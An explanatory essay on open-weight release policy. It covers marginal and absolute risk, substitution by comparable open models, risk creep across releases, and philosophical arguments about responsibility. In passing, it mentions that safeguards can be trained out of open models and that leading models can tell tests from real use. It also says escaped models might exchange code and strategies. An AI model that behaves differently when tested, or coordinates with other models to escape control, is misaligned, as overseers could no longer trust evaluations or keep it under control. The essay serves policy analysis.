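# What Withholding Model Weights Still Achieves Once a Comparable Open Model Exists

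## What is being withheld and what counts as a comparable open model

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, often billions or trillions of them, that determine its output for any input. If the developer publishes them, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it on their own hardware and alter it. If the developer withholds them, it can still sell access to the model by running it on its own servers and answering customers' requests. Anthropic's Claude models work this way, as do most of OpenAI's GPT models.

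A developer may withhold a model's weights out of concern that someone might misuse them to write malware or make a biological weapon. This reason looks weaker once another company has published a model of similar ability, since a person who can't get the private model can use the public one. AI companies, governments and researchers disagree about how much weaker it becomes, largely because they mean different things by "similar" and "risk".

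### Weights, base models and post-training

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explains in the *Background* chapter of *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that a model's weights are numbers produced by training. The developer runs the model through many examples, and this process adjusts the weights to serve the objective the developer has set. For a language model, the examples total trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

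*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds such models, reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. Few leading releases go that far. Mozilla examined sixteen notable ones for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. This hardly matters to someone who wants to misuse a model, because the weights, standard software and enough computing power are sufficient.

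A long first stage of training on general text produces the base model, which has learned a great deal but is poor at following instructions. Post-training then shapes its skills and behaviour, including its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews research suggesting that most of a model's core knowledge comes from the first stage and is hard to remove afterwards. Post-training can still add a lot. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power spent on that stage. Its score on Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

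Anyone who holds published weights can train them further to make a derivative. A fair comparison between two models therefore has to cover what people could turn each one into, as well as how each behaves at release. For a given harm, a public model is comparable to a withheld one if it matches the withheld model on the capabilities that matter for that harm. General benchmark scores are a rough guide at best, and whether a public model is as good as a closed one can depend on the task. Amazon (2026), announcing its own open-weight model Ergo, reported tests in which the public model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra by 77.9 to 71.2 on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, but trailed it by 35.7 to 67.9 on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific tasks.

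### Why a release is permanent

If a closed model turns out to be harmful, its developer can patch it or switch it off. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and people were downloading them more than three million times a month. If that model turned out to be harmful, OpenAI could stop offering the file but could not patch or switch off the copies people had already downloaded.

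Other people can also pass those copies on. NTIA notes that the French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Restrictions on who may have the weights are also hard to enforce. Meta set some for its first LLaMA model, but the weights leaked online in March 2023. Licences can forbid harmful uses, but they don't stop people who ignore them.

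Once the weights are released, the developer also normally sees none of the requests that people make on their own machines, so it cannot detect misuse and cut off the user's access. Casper and colleagues describe filters on a model's inputs and outputs as trivial to disable for anyone who has the weights. Refusals built into the model are harder to remove, but enough further training will undo them, and people have already published thousands of text models with the safeguards trained out.

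A published model becomes harder to get when hosting companies drop it, and NTIA points out that large models tend to depend on commercial data centres, so takedown requests can have some effect. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as "3T-class", roughly three trillion weights, so hardly anyone will run it on a laptop. Still, a developer that publishes a model because it wrongly thought an equal one was already available cannot undo the release. If it instead withholds the model and later decides it was overcautious, it can publish then, though it will have lost the benefits of openness in the meantime.

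### The claim that a misuser will simply use the other model

The case against withholding is strongest when a public model really is equal to the one a company keeps private. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can then download the public model, strip out its safeguards and carry on as planned, so the company has prevented nothing by withholding its own. Meanwhile, honest users go without the company's weights, including hospitals that cannot send patient data to an outside server.

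Meta's safety framework of February 2025 uses something close to this reasoning. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes its definition, under which a model reaches the "critical" threshold if a specified threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two public models would each be enough for the attack, neither reaches the threshold.

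A more modest claim is that the added risk is small. In its May 2025 policy, which Williams and colleagues also quote, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because the increase in risk attributable to Anthropic would be "small". The passage is about safeguards, not publishing weights, but the same reasoning applies to both.

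People often confuse the claim that a release adds no risk with the claim that it adds only a little. The difference matters because small risks from twenty releases may add up to a large one. The claim of no added risk also assumes, among other things, that misusers know about the public model, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from having both.

### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the choice of baseline

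Absolute risk is the total expected harm in the world with the model released. Marginal risk is the difference between that harm and the harm expected in a stated baseline without the release. Williams and colleagues note that marginal risk is generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are too rare to give a reliable absolute figure. But marginal risk is meaningless without a stated baseline, and Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, found that developers were inconsistent about stating theirs. Alaga and Chen distinguish a pre-AI baseline, a world without modern AI systems (for example, with only 2023-level technology), from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

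These can differ widely. In an invented example, a country suffers 100 serious online frauds a year with 2023-level technology. A company publishes model A, and the figure rises to 120. Another company then publishes model B, which is about as capable, and the figure rises to 121.

| Measure for model B | Frauds a year |
|---|---|
| Absolute risk, with A and B both public | 121 |
| Marginal risk against the pre-AI baseline | 21 |
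| Marginal risk against the post-AI baseline | 1 |

The developer of B can truthfully report that its release added one fraud, but it is also true that the country now has 21 more frauds than it used to. If the substitution argument held in full, the last figure in the table would be zero and the other two would be 120 and 20, so the country would still have the 20 frauds that A added. The result also depends on the order of release. If B had come out first, its developer would have been responsible for most of the rise. Alaga and Chen warn that under a post-AI baseline every model can look safe while the total harm becomes unacceptable.

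### From "counterfactual possession" to a framework for marginal risk

The question of what attackers would have anyway predates current models. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version, partly to show that withholding was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) discussed this dispute in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They used the term "counterfactual possession" for the students' point that a would-be attacker might get the knowledge even without publication. The more likely this is, the less difference publication makes.

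An attacker might get the same knowledge without a given paper by discovering it independently, learning it from other attackers, or reading it in another research group's publication. When judging how much difference publishing makes, Shevlane and Dafoe count the first two routes but not the third. They write that researchers should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They apply the same rule to the argument that a paper adds little to what is already published. In an appendix, they recommend judging a whole line of research rather than a single paper, since later work tends to fix the weaknesses that made one model look harmless. For example, GPT-2's text was hard to steer, and other groups soon began to fix that.

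This rule guides the decision but doesn't settle whether the other model is in fact a substitute, and it seems more persuasive in some cases than in others. If two labs each publish because they expect the other to, their shared excuse makes both predictions come true, and the rule disallows that excuse. If the other model is already on thousands of hard drives, withholding this one will not undo that release. Withholding can still affect the next developer's decision, because publishing would give that developer one more precedent to cite.

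Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that a publication most benefits people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. Weights matter most to those who could not afford to train a model. A hostile state with its own AI researchers may lose little when a company withholds its weights, but they object to arguing from such cases alone, because most wrongdoers have far less talent and computing power.

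Four years later, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the comparison into a procedure. They define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. An analyst works through six steps for each kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who that someone is. A lone hacker and a state agency have different resources.
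2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, again without open models. These may be technical, like spam filters, or legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds nothing on this count.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against whatever is new, including with the help of open models.
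6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They tried the procedure on two cases and got opposite results. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, attackers already had tools for the job, and defenders could use the new models too. They made this judgment in February 2024, about models much weaker than today's. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found considerable marginal risk. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but a user could now tune an open image model to depict a particular person and share it with people who had no skill, and many of these models run on a phone.

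They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. They note that this does not make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show a marginal risk. They also acknowledge that their method covers only known risks, offers no way to weigh risks against benefits, and does not get developers to coordinate.

Steps 2 and 3 are also hard to apply to a second release because they assume that no open models exist, whereas the substitution argument assumes that one already does. Kapoor and colleagues do allow other baselines in step 4. They make the substitution point most plainly in their image case, where people will go on misusing models already released even if future ones have robust safeguards.

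### How NTIA used the idea

NTIA wrote its July 2024 report because Executive Order 14110 required the government to study openly available weights. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from non-AI technology or lesser AI models, and greater than the risk from weights already public. The last comparison brings existing open models into American policy. NTIA reasoned that nobody can "un-release" weights, so a restriction mainly affects future models, and the government should ask whether those would be substantially more dangerous than what people already have.

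Advocates of release tend to leave out NTIA's warning that using marginal risk does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model merely because equally unsafe systems exist. The warning is compatible with the marginal risk comparison, which was meant to keep the government from treating open models more harshly than similar alternatives and did not establish that any particular developer should publish.

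The agency assessed two threats to public safety in these terms: help for non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and offensive cyber operations. The evidence was a problem because most research used models that were already out, which gave a baseline but little information about the next release. NTIA also conceded that proof of a danger might arrive only after the weights were released. In its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, it advised against restricting open weights "at this time" and told the government to monitor the field and keep the option of restricting some classes of weights later.

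### The leading open-weight models in late 2026

The baseline has risen considerably since then. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models starts with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. Later entries include DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss in August 2025, Kimi K3 in July 2026 and, soon after, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro as the leading open-weight model as of 3 December 2026 and put it about three months behind the best closed models. Moonshot launched it as a service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026) reported the next day that they were on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that on launch day the model scored 55 on the Artificial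 Analysis index, which combines many tests. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and no open-weight model had come so close to the top before.

The strongest American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison was Amazon's Ergo, whose weights were released on 1 December. In its announcement, Amazon compared Ergo with Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3, Inkling 2 Small, Mistral Large 4 and Meta's Muse Spark Open, which is a fair list of the models a new release now has to match.

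Kimi K3.1 Pro may be a poor comparison for cyberattacks, though it is the obvious candidate for an equal model that is already public. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). If the cut worked and outsiders cannot cheaply train the skills back in, a company withholding a model that is good at hacking still has something the public does not.

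## When a second release adds no risk in theory

Suppose that model A is already public and another company is deciding whether to publish model B. How much risk B adds depends on everyone who might use it to do harm. For each of these people, take the chance that they succeed with both models public, subtract the chance that they succeed with only A public, and multiply the difference by the harm that a success would cause. The added risk is the sum of the results:

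Added risk of B = Σᵢ [pᵢ(A and B) − pᵢ(A)] × hᵢ

Here pᵢ is the chance that misuser i succeeds within a year, given the models in brackets, and hᵢ is the harm if they do. The total is B's marginal risk relative to a post-AI baseline that includes A.

### What has to be true for the sum to be zero

If we set aside for now the possibility that B helps defenders, no term in the sum is negative, because an extra tool rarely makes an attacker less likely to succeed. The total is therefore zero only if every term is zero, which means B must leave each misuser's chance of success unchanged.

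That can happen because B is useless to a particular person, who may lack the skill or the hardware to run either model. Otherwise the person must already be able to get from A everything that B offers. Williams and colleagues set out what this requires in their October 2025 brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. Assuming that the two models are equally capable, Williams and colleagues list three conditions:

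- Misusers know about the existing model and what it can do for them.
- They can switch to it with little trouble.
- Having both models gives them no extra benefit.

The reasoning about safeguards also applies to weights, as it does with Anthropic's policy. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold, and they don't claim the list is complete.

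Awareness can fail because a criminal may pick the best-known model, even if an obscure one would be more useful. If B comes from a famous company, its release may reach people who had never heard of A. This seems less of a problem when A is already at the top of the public rankings, though a general ranking doesn't show which model would help most with a particular crime.

Switching models is probably easy in most cases, according to Williams and colleagues, but computing requirements can get in the way. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot recommended at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, while the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models runs on a single chip with 80 GB of memory. Those two models are not equally capable, but an open model as good as Kimi K3 that ran on one chip would reach people who have never been able to run Kimi K3 themselves. They could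 rent Kimi K3 from a hosting company, but the host might notice what they were doing.

The condition about having both models is hard to satisfy because models with the same overall score can have different strengths. An attacker might use A to write the code and B to write the emails that trick people into running it. Williams and colleagues cite experimental work on such combinations.

Two models that are equal at release may also diverge later. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model that only replicates already cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal net risk, but a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm may follow. If people build better hacking tools from B than from A, the two chances in the formula start to differ months after the company has made its decision.

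### A worked example

Suppose 100 people want to commit a certain crime. Without an open model, each has a 0.5% chance of succeeding this year, so the expected number of successes is 0.5. A model raises the chance to 2% for anyone who can use it.

Sixty of them can use A. Once A is public, those 60 account for 1.2 expected successes and the other 40 for 0.2. The total rises from 0.5 to 1.4, so A adds 0.9.

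B is exactly as capable as A, but another 20 people can use it, perhaps because it runs on cheaper hardware. Now 80 people have a 2% chance and 20 still have 0.5%, for a total of 1.7, which is 0.3 more than with A alone.

| Models public | Expected successes | Added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | – |
| A | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| A and B, with full substitution | 1.4 | 0 |
| A and B, with 20 more people able to use B | 1.7 | 0.3 |
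| The same, if having both lifts the chance to 2.2% | 1.86 | 0.46 |

The third row is the case advocates of release have in mind, in which everyone who can use B can already use A. In the last row, all 80 people gain a further 0.2 percentage points from having both models, which adds 0.16 to the 0.3. This assumes that the 20 newcomers can also use A once they have B, for instance because B helps them set it up. If only the original 60 can combine the two, the increase is 0.12 instead.

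A capability test would find no difference between A and B, yet releasing B adds 0.3 to the risk, a third of the 0.9 that A added. The company can fairly point out that withholding B doesn't reduce the risk from A, but it would still avoid the additional 0.3.

How much an extra 0.3 successes a year matters depends on the harm each one does. If each success costs £10 million, B adds £3 million a year in expected losses. That falls to £300,000 if the 20 newcomers are amateurs who would do only a tenth of that damage. For a mass-casualty weapon, even a tiny change in the chance of success could matter more than either figure. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, even if it is reasonable to ignore the same chance of killing one.

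### When misusers get a substitute only later

In the example, each person either can use A or can't. In practice, people who can't use it today may be able to next year, or may steal or build an equivalent. Commey models this by giving each group a rate λ at which its members obtain an adequate substitute. A member has one by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt). If q is the model's usefulness to that group, publishing it now raises the group's expected capability at time t by q × e^(−λt).

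Commey's illustrative rate at which sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute is 0.95 a year. At that rate, 61% would have one after one year and 85% after two, so a release adds 39% of the model's full usefulness at one year and 15% at two. Opportunistic attackers have few other routes, so their rate is near zero and they gain almost all of the model's full usefulness from a release, even if a foreign intelligence agency could easily have managed without it.

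The same formula applies to defenders. At Commey's illustrative rate of 0.70, half of them would still lack a substitute after a year, so withholding would delay them more than it delayed the sophisticated attackers. Commey also considers a hostile state that already holds an equivalent model. Withholding takes nothing from that state, but it may deprive defenders of a tool they could run on their own machines. Publishing is then the better choice if the gains to defenders and other users outweigh the extra opportunistic misuse and the drawback of never being able to recall the weights. Because better defence lowers every attacker's chance of success, B's added risk could even be negative.

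A company might withhold B for a while so that selected defenders can use it first. This head start helps little if attackers already have A. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average to put the model to use and attackers take three months to find a substitute. Even with a year's exclusive access, the defenders have only an 11% chance of finishing before the attackers do.

These figures illustrate the argument and are not estimates of real delays. Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and keeping the model under the developer's control was the best policy in 18.3% of them. The share was 7.7% with narrower ranges for the assumptions and 32.3% with wider ones. Nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute, or how many people would attack only if a public release made it easy, and Commey lists both among the missing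 data.

### Accidents and loss of control

The formula covers deliberate misuse, as does the six-step procedure of Kapoor and colleagues, who expressly left out scenarios in which AI systems take over. The substitution argument is weaker for other dangers because it depends on a person who wants a certain result and will find another way to get it. People harmed by bad medical advice from B, for example, were not looking for a model that would give it.

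Williams and colleagues expect accident risks, such as harmful health advice or help with a suicide attempt, to grow with the number of users. Suppose A has a million users and seriously harms one in 100,000 of them each year, or ten people. B is equally flawed and attracts 500,000 users, of whom 200,000 would otherwise have used A. The other 300,000 are new, so releasing B raises the total by three people a year. It would add no harm only if all of its users would otherwise have used A or something just as bad.

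The number of models also matters for loss of control, meaning that an AI system escapes human direction. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second such model could double the probability. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one model causes it is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The probability could be lower if both models share a flaw that makes them fail in the same circumstances. It could be higher if the models interact, and Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models might exchange code and strategies.

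Marginal risk can be small only because the existing risk is already large. If each of two models independently had a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, the second would raise the total risk only from 90% to 99%, and its developer could truthfully report a marginal risk of nine percentage points.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

People also use substitution as a moral defence. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 essay, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Most people would reject the same excuse from a hired killer or the supervisor of a gas chamber. Glover nevertheless thinks that anyone who judges acts by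 their consequences will find it hard to refute.

The claim that an act does no harm is easier to refute when the act makes a small difference than when it makes none. In Glover's story, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm. A company that rounds its 0.3 expected crimes down to zero makes the same mistake, but Glover's reasoning doesn't apply to a company whose model adds no expected crimes.

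For that case, Glover looks at side effects. A scientist who turns down the job can do something useful instead, and can campaign against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite. The refusal may also make colleagues a little less willing to do the work. Glover uses the term "spirals" for effects in which one person's choice influences the next person's, and so on, as in a run on a currency. A company that withholds B might start a small spiral if its restraint makes the next developer more cautious. But Glover admits that side effects won't always be enough. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by accepting the job, and an obscure AI company might likewise influence nobody.

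Glover dismisses the reply "What if everyone did that?" because the answer depends on how one describes the act. It would be terrible if every scientist developed chemical weapons, but if each did so only where an equally good scientist would otherwise take the job, there would be no more weapons than before. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to ask what decision one would want across the whole field has the same problem. Publishing any dangerous model is a bad rule for the field, but publishing one only when everyone who could misuse it already has an equivalent is a rule much harder to object to, although companies might apply it carelessly.

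### Two killers and one victim

Another answer is that people can do wrong together even when no individual's act makes a difference. Kagan (2011) explains in *Do I Make a Difference?* that if acts are wrong only because of the difference they make, no one in such cases seems to have done wrong. Parfit imagines that X and Y shoot him at the same moment, and that either bullet alone would have killed him. X and Y could each argue that Parfit would have died anyway. Parfit calls it absurd to conclude that neither did wrong, and argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

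Model releases usually come one after another, so two of Parfit's other cases fit them better. In one, X tricks Parfit into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, but Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. Parfit holds that both act wrongly, because he would have lived only if both had acted differently. In the other case, Y knows about the poison and can save a third person's life, but only in a way that also kills Parfit at once. Parfit thinks Y is right to save the third person. X alone is responsible, because without the poison Y would not have killed Parfit.

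If B really adds no harm, the difference suggests asking whether its developer would have published B had A not existed. If so, the company resembles the killer who acts regardless of the poison. If it kept B private while B had no equal, and publishes it now so that hospitals can use it, it looks more like the rescuer. The company's past behaviour is some evidence of which it is.

Parfit later withdrew part of this. In the draft paper *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he still held that the two gunmen together act wrongly, but he no longer concluded that each of them acts wrongly, if "wrongly" refers only to what their acts cause. He treated blame as a separate matter that depends on what each man intended. The chapter *Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects Parfit's earlier view and argues that intentions help determine whether such acts are permissible.

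The 1988 draft also gives a practical reason for restraint. Each person should hold back if doing so has no downside and there is even the slightest chance that enough others will hold back to make a difference. Withholding a model does have downsides, though, and A's developer can no longer hold back, so the argument is weaker here and depends on how withholding affects later releases.

### What the asbestos cases show about responsibility

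*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes two factories beside a river, where pollution from either one will kill the fish. If the factories decide at the same time whether to pollute, neither can guarantee that the fish survive. Under a strict test, which holds people responsible only for what they could have prevented, the fish may die without anyone being responsible.

Courts have faced this problem with the usual "but-for" test, under which a defendant caused a harm only if it would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill even if that owner had provided protection. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five owners liable anyway.

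The analogy fits some AI harms better than others. All five mines exposed the worker to asbestos. If a blackmailer makes fake sexual images with two models, both developers contributed to the result. But if an attacker uses only B, then A contributed nothing to that attack. B's developer would have to argue that it shouldn't be liable for harm done with its model because the attacker could have used A instead, which seems a poor defence. Williams and colleagues also warn that if a company weakens its safeguards after a competitor does, it will find it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen the risk, because it once took precautions against it. A company that withheld B because of a stated danger and then published it might have the same trouble.

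Defenders of release can accept all of this and still reply that responsibility and prevention are separate questions. A court decides who should pay for the worker's illness, and it can hold an owner liable while agreeing that this owner's precautions alone would not have prevented the illness. Glover similarly separates the choice between two acts from the judgement of a person's character, and criticises people who avoid doing wrong themselves when this leaves others worse off. If withholding B stops no attacks, it keeps the company's conscience clear but leaves the people who needed the weights worse off.

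One of Parfit's examples also supports this reply. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people are enough to raise the lift that will save them. A fifth person could help and claim a share of the credit, but should instead save ten people elsewhere. By the same reasoning, if keeping B private would protect nobody, its developer should look for something that would, such as helping software companies fix the flaws that A can already find.

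The reply is sound when B adds no risk. That requires all of GovAI's conditions to hold for everyone B could help to do harm, and B to cause no additional accidents. Liability can still prevent harm by changing what everyone does. If all five mine owners expect to pay, all five have a reason to protect their workers. But if four provide no protection, the worker falls ill whatever the fifth does.

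## How risk can build up when the baseline moves

Once model B is published, it becomes part of the baseline for model C, and C, once published, becomes part of the baseline for D. If every developer may add a little to the existing risk, the total can rise a lot without anyone approving a large increase. This process is a ratchet because nobody can recall published weights, so the risk they add falls only if defences improve.

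### "Boiling frog" and "risk creep"

Most people who make this criticism also think marginal risk is a useful idea. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, described a high-level consensus in favour of using it for open models, because it keeps restrictions in proportion to the danger. The report adds that companies or regulators must first settle on a stable level of tolerable risk. Otherwise they may accept one small increase after another until someone releases an unacceptably dangerous model.

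A month later, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warned that using existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk". They were most worried about open weights, and they thought comparing a new open-weight model with the last one was no basis for releasing it.

Alaga and Chen then tied the problem to the choice between pre-AI and post-AI baselines. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, used the term "risk creep" in a 2025 report on risk thresholds to describe how several models can each stay under the limit for a "net new" risk but together raise the risk considerably. The admission is notable because the Forum's members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the companies that a stricter baseline would restrict.

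Williams and colleagues distinguish two ways safety standards can erode. In the "boiling frog" version, several companies each judge their own contribution to the risk to be small, and nobody tracks the total. In a "race to the bottom", one company drops its safeguards and its competitors quickly follow to avoid losing business, so the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone. The problem is worse for weights because a company that regrets releasing them cannot take them back, whereas it can restore safeguards it has removed.

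They also point out that the comparison would look strange in aviation, where a company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, under a principle known as GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". But GAMAB forbids a new system from being more dangerous than the state of the art. Because it doesn't allow even small increases in risk, they can't accumulate.

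The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* goes further and objects to making marginal risk an accepted concept, arguing that it justifies unacceptable risk-taking. A commenter replied that people who build advanced AI don't defend their work that way, but believe their contribution improves the odds of a good future. That may be true of the decision to build such systems, but it is less convincing for decisions about safeguards, because Williams and colleagues found at least six companies whose policies refer, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models.

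The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns, citing Alaga and Chen, that increases from successive releases can compound into a substantial rise in total risk, even if each one appears acceptable. Williams and colleagues cite them too, along with the Frontier Model Forum. These warnings therefore repeat one line of reasoning, and none of them comes with a measurement of how much risk any actual series of releases has added.

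### The arithmetic

Suppose that misuse of open models causes 100 units of expected harm a year, that each new release is allowed to raise this by up to 5%, and that every developer uses the full allowance.

| Releases so far | Expected harm | Increase the latest developer reports | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 105.0 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 121.6 | 5% | 22% |
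| 5 | 127.6 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 162.9 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 207.9 | 5% | 108% |

All fifteen developers can truthfully report an increase of 5%, but the harm has slightly more than doubled, because 1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08. A cap of 25% above the starting point would allow the first four releases and block the fifth unless it added no more than 2.8%. Once the total reached the cap, only models that added nothing would pass.

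The result depends heavily on the size of the step. At 1% per release, harm rises 16% after fifteen releases and takes 70 to double. At 10%, it doubles within eight. Nobody knows which figure is realistic, so the table illustrates what a rule permits and isn't a forecast. Growth must slow down eventually, since no attacker's chance of success can exceed 100%, but a chance that starts at 2% can double five times before reaching that limit.

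Part of the growth comes from stating the allowance as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the table, the first release adds 5 units of harm and the fifteenth adds 9.9, though both count as 5%. If the rule allowed 5 units per release instead, the total would reach 175 rather than 208 by the fifteenth release, but it would still have no upper limit.

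A percentage allowance also rewards developers for splitting up a large step. A company whose new model would raise the harm by 25% fails the test. If it may count its own earlier releases as part of the baseline, it can instead publish five weaker versions that each add 5%, and raise the harm by 28% in total. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that it is often unclear whether the baseline includes a company's own systems or only those of its competitors. It is also unclear whether to count models that competitors will probably release later. If companies do count them, the baseline rises before those models are released, and each company may act recklessly because it expects the others to.

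This arithmetic gives a reason for withholding that a developer's own comparison leaves out. Suppose the eighth of the fifteen developers keeps its weights private. By its own calculation, this avoids 7.0 units of harm a year. But if the seven developers that follow each stay within 5% of what is then public, the sequence ends at 198.0 instead of 207.9, because every later increase starts from a lower level. By then, the decision avoids 9.9 units a year.

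The extra benefit disappears if later developers ignore the limit, because the missing step makes no lasting difference once the ninth developer publishes whatever it has built. The ratchet critique is therefore strongest where the baseline influences what companies publish. If the pace of research sets the level of risk instead, changing the baseline will have little effect beyond the paperwork.

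### How risk gets in when every model is supposed to be comparable

Someone who favours open release can accept the whole table and reply that it doesn't apply to comparable models, because releases that add no risk don't move the baseline, however many there are. This is correct if the models are comparable in the strict sense that every misuser could already get everything the new model offers. Critics therefore need to explain how a series of models that seem comparable could still raise the risk.

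The simplest explanation is that a policy that blocks only "meaningful" increases in risk allows real ones that someone considers too small to matter. Raman and colleagues define a "substantial" increase as something more than a detectable one. They don't want to punish developers for running tests sensitive enough to find small effects, and they recommend treating such a finding as a reason to test further. This makes sense for a single model, but a long series of detectable, insubstantial increases is how risk builds up as the baseline moves.

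Errors in testing can have the same effect even if the rule allows no increase at all. Suppose every new model tests as exactly as dangerous as the most dangerous public one, but half are actually 5% more dangerous and half are 5% less. These errors don't cancel out, because misusers can choose the most dangerous model, which remains available after less dangerous ones are released. The harm would rise by an average of 2.5% per release, or about 45% after fifteen releases (1.025¹⁵ ≈ 1.45), even though no developer knowingly added any.

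Errors of this size are plausible. Companies find it difficult to assess even their own models, according to Williams and colleagues. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Judging a competitor's model is harder if a company relies on published results, which may come from different tests or exaggerate the model's performance. Williams and colleagues add that commercial pressure can bias the judgement, and a company that wants to publish its model's weights has a reason to overrate the competitor's model. These problems should be smaller when the competitor's model is open, because the company can download it and run the same tests on both. Some difficulty remains because leading models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk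 Management Framework*.

A developer can also make a new model appear to add no capability by comparing it with a different rival on each benchmark. Suppose an attack requires working malware and a convincing email. Model A succeeds at the malware 60% of the time and at the email 30% of the time, and model B's rates are the reverse. If the two steps are independent, an attacker who uses only one of these models has an 18% chance of completing both. Model C succeeds at each step 60% of the time. It only matches the best existing model on each step, but an attacker who switches to it from A or B alone doubles their chance to 36%. An attacker who uses A for the malware and B for the email already has a 36% chance and gains nothing from C. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how many attackers would bother to use two models.

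Finally, a developer may count closed models as already available. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends comparing an open release with proprietary models as well as existing tools, and reserves the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the most capable closed models. A developer could then conclude that an open model adds nothing new, even though it is the first model with its level of ability that anyone can download.

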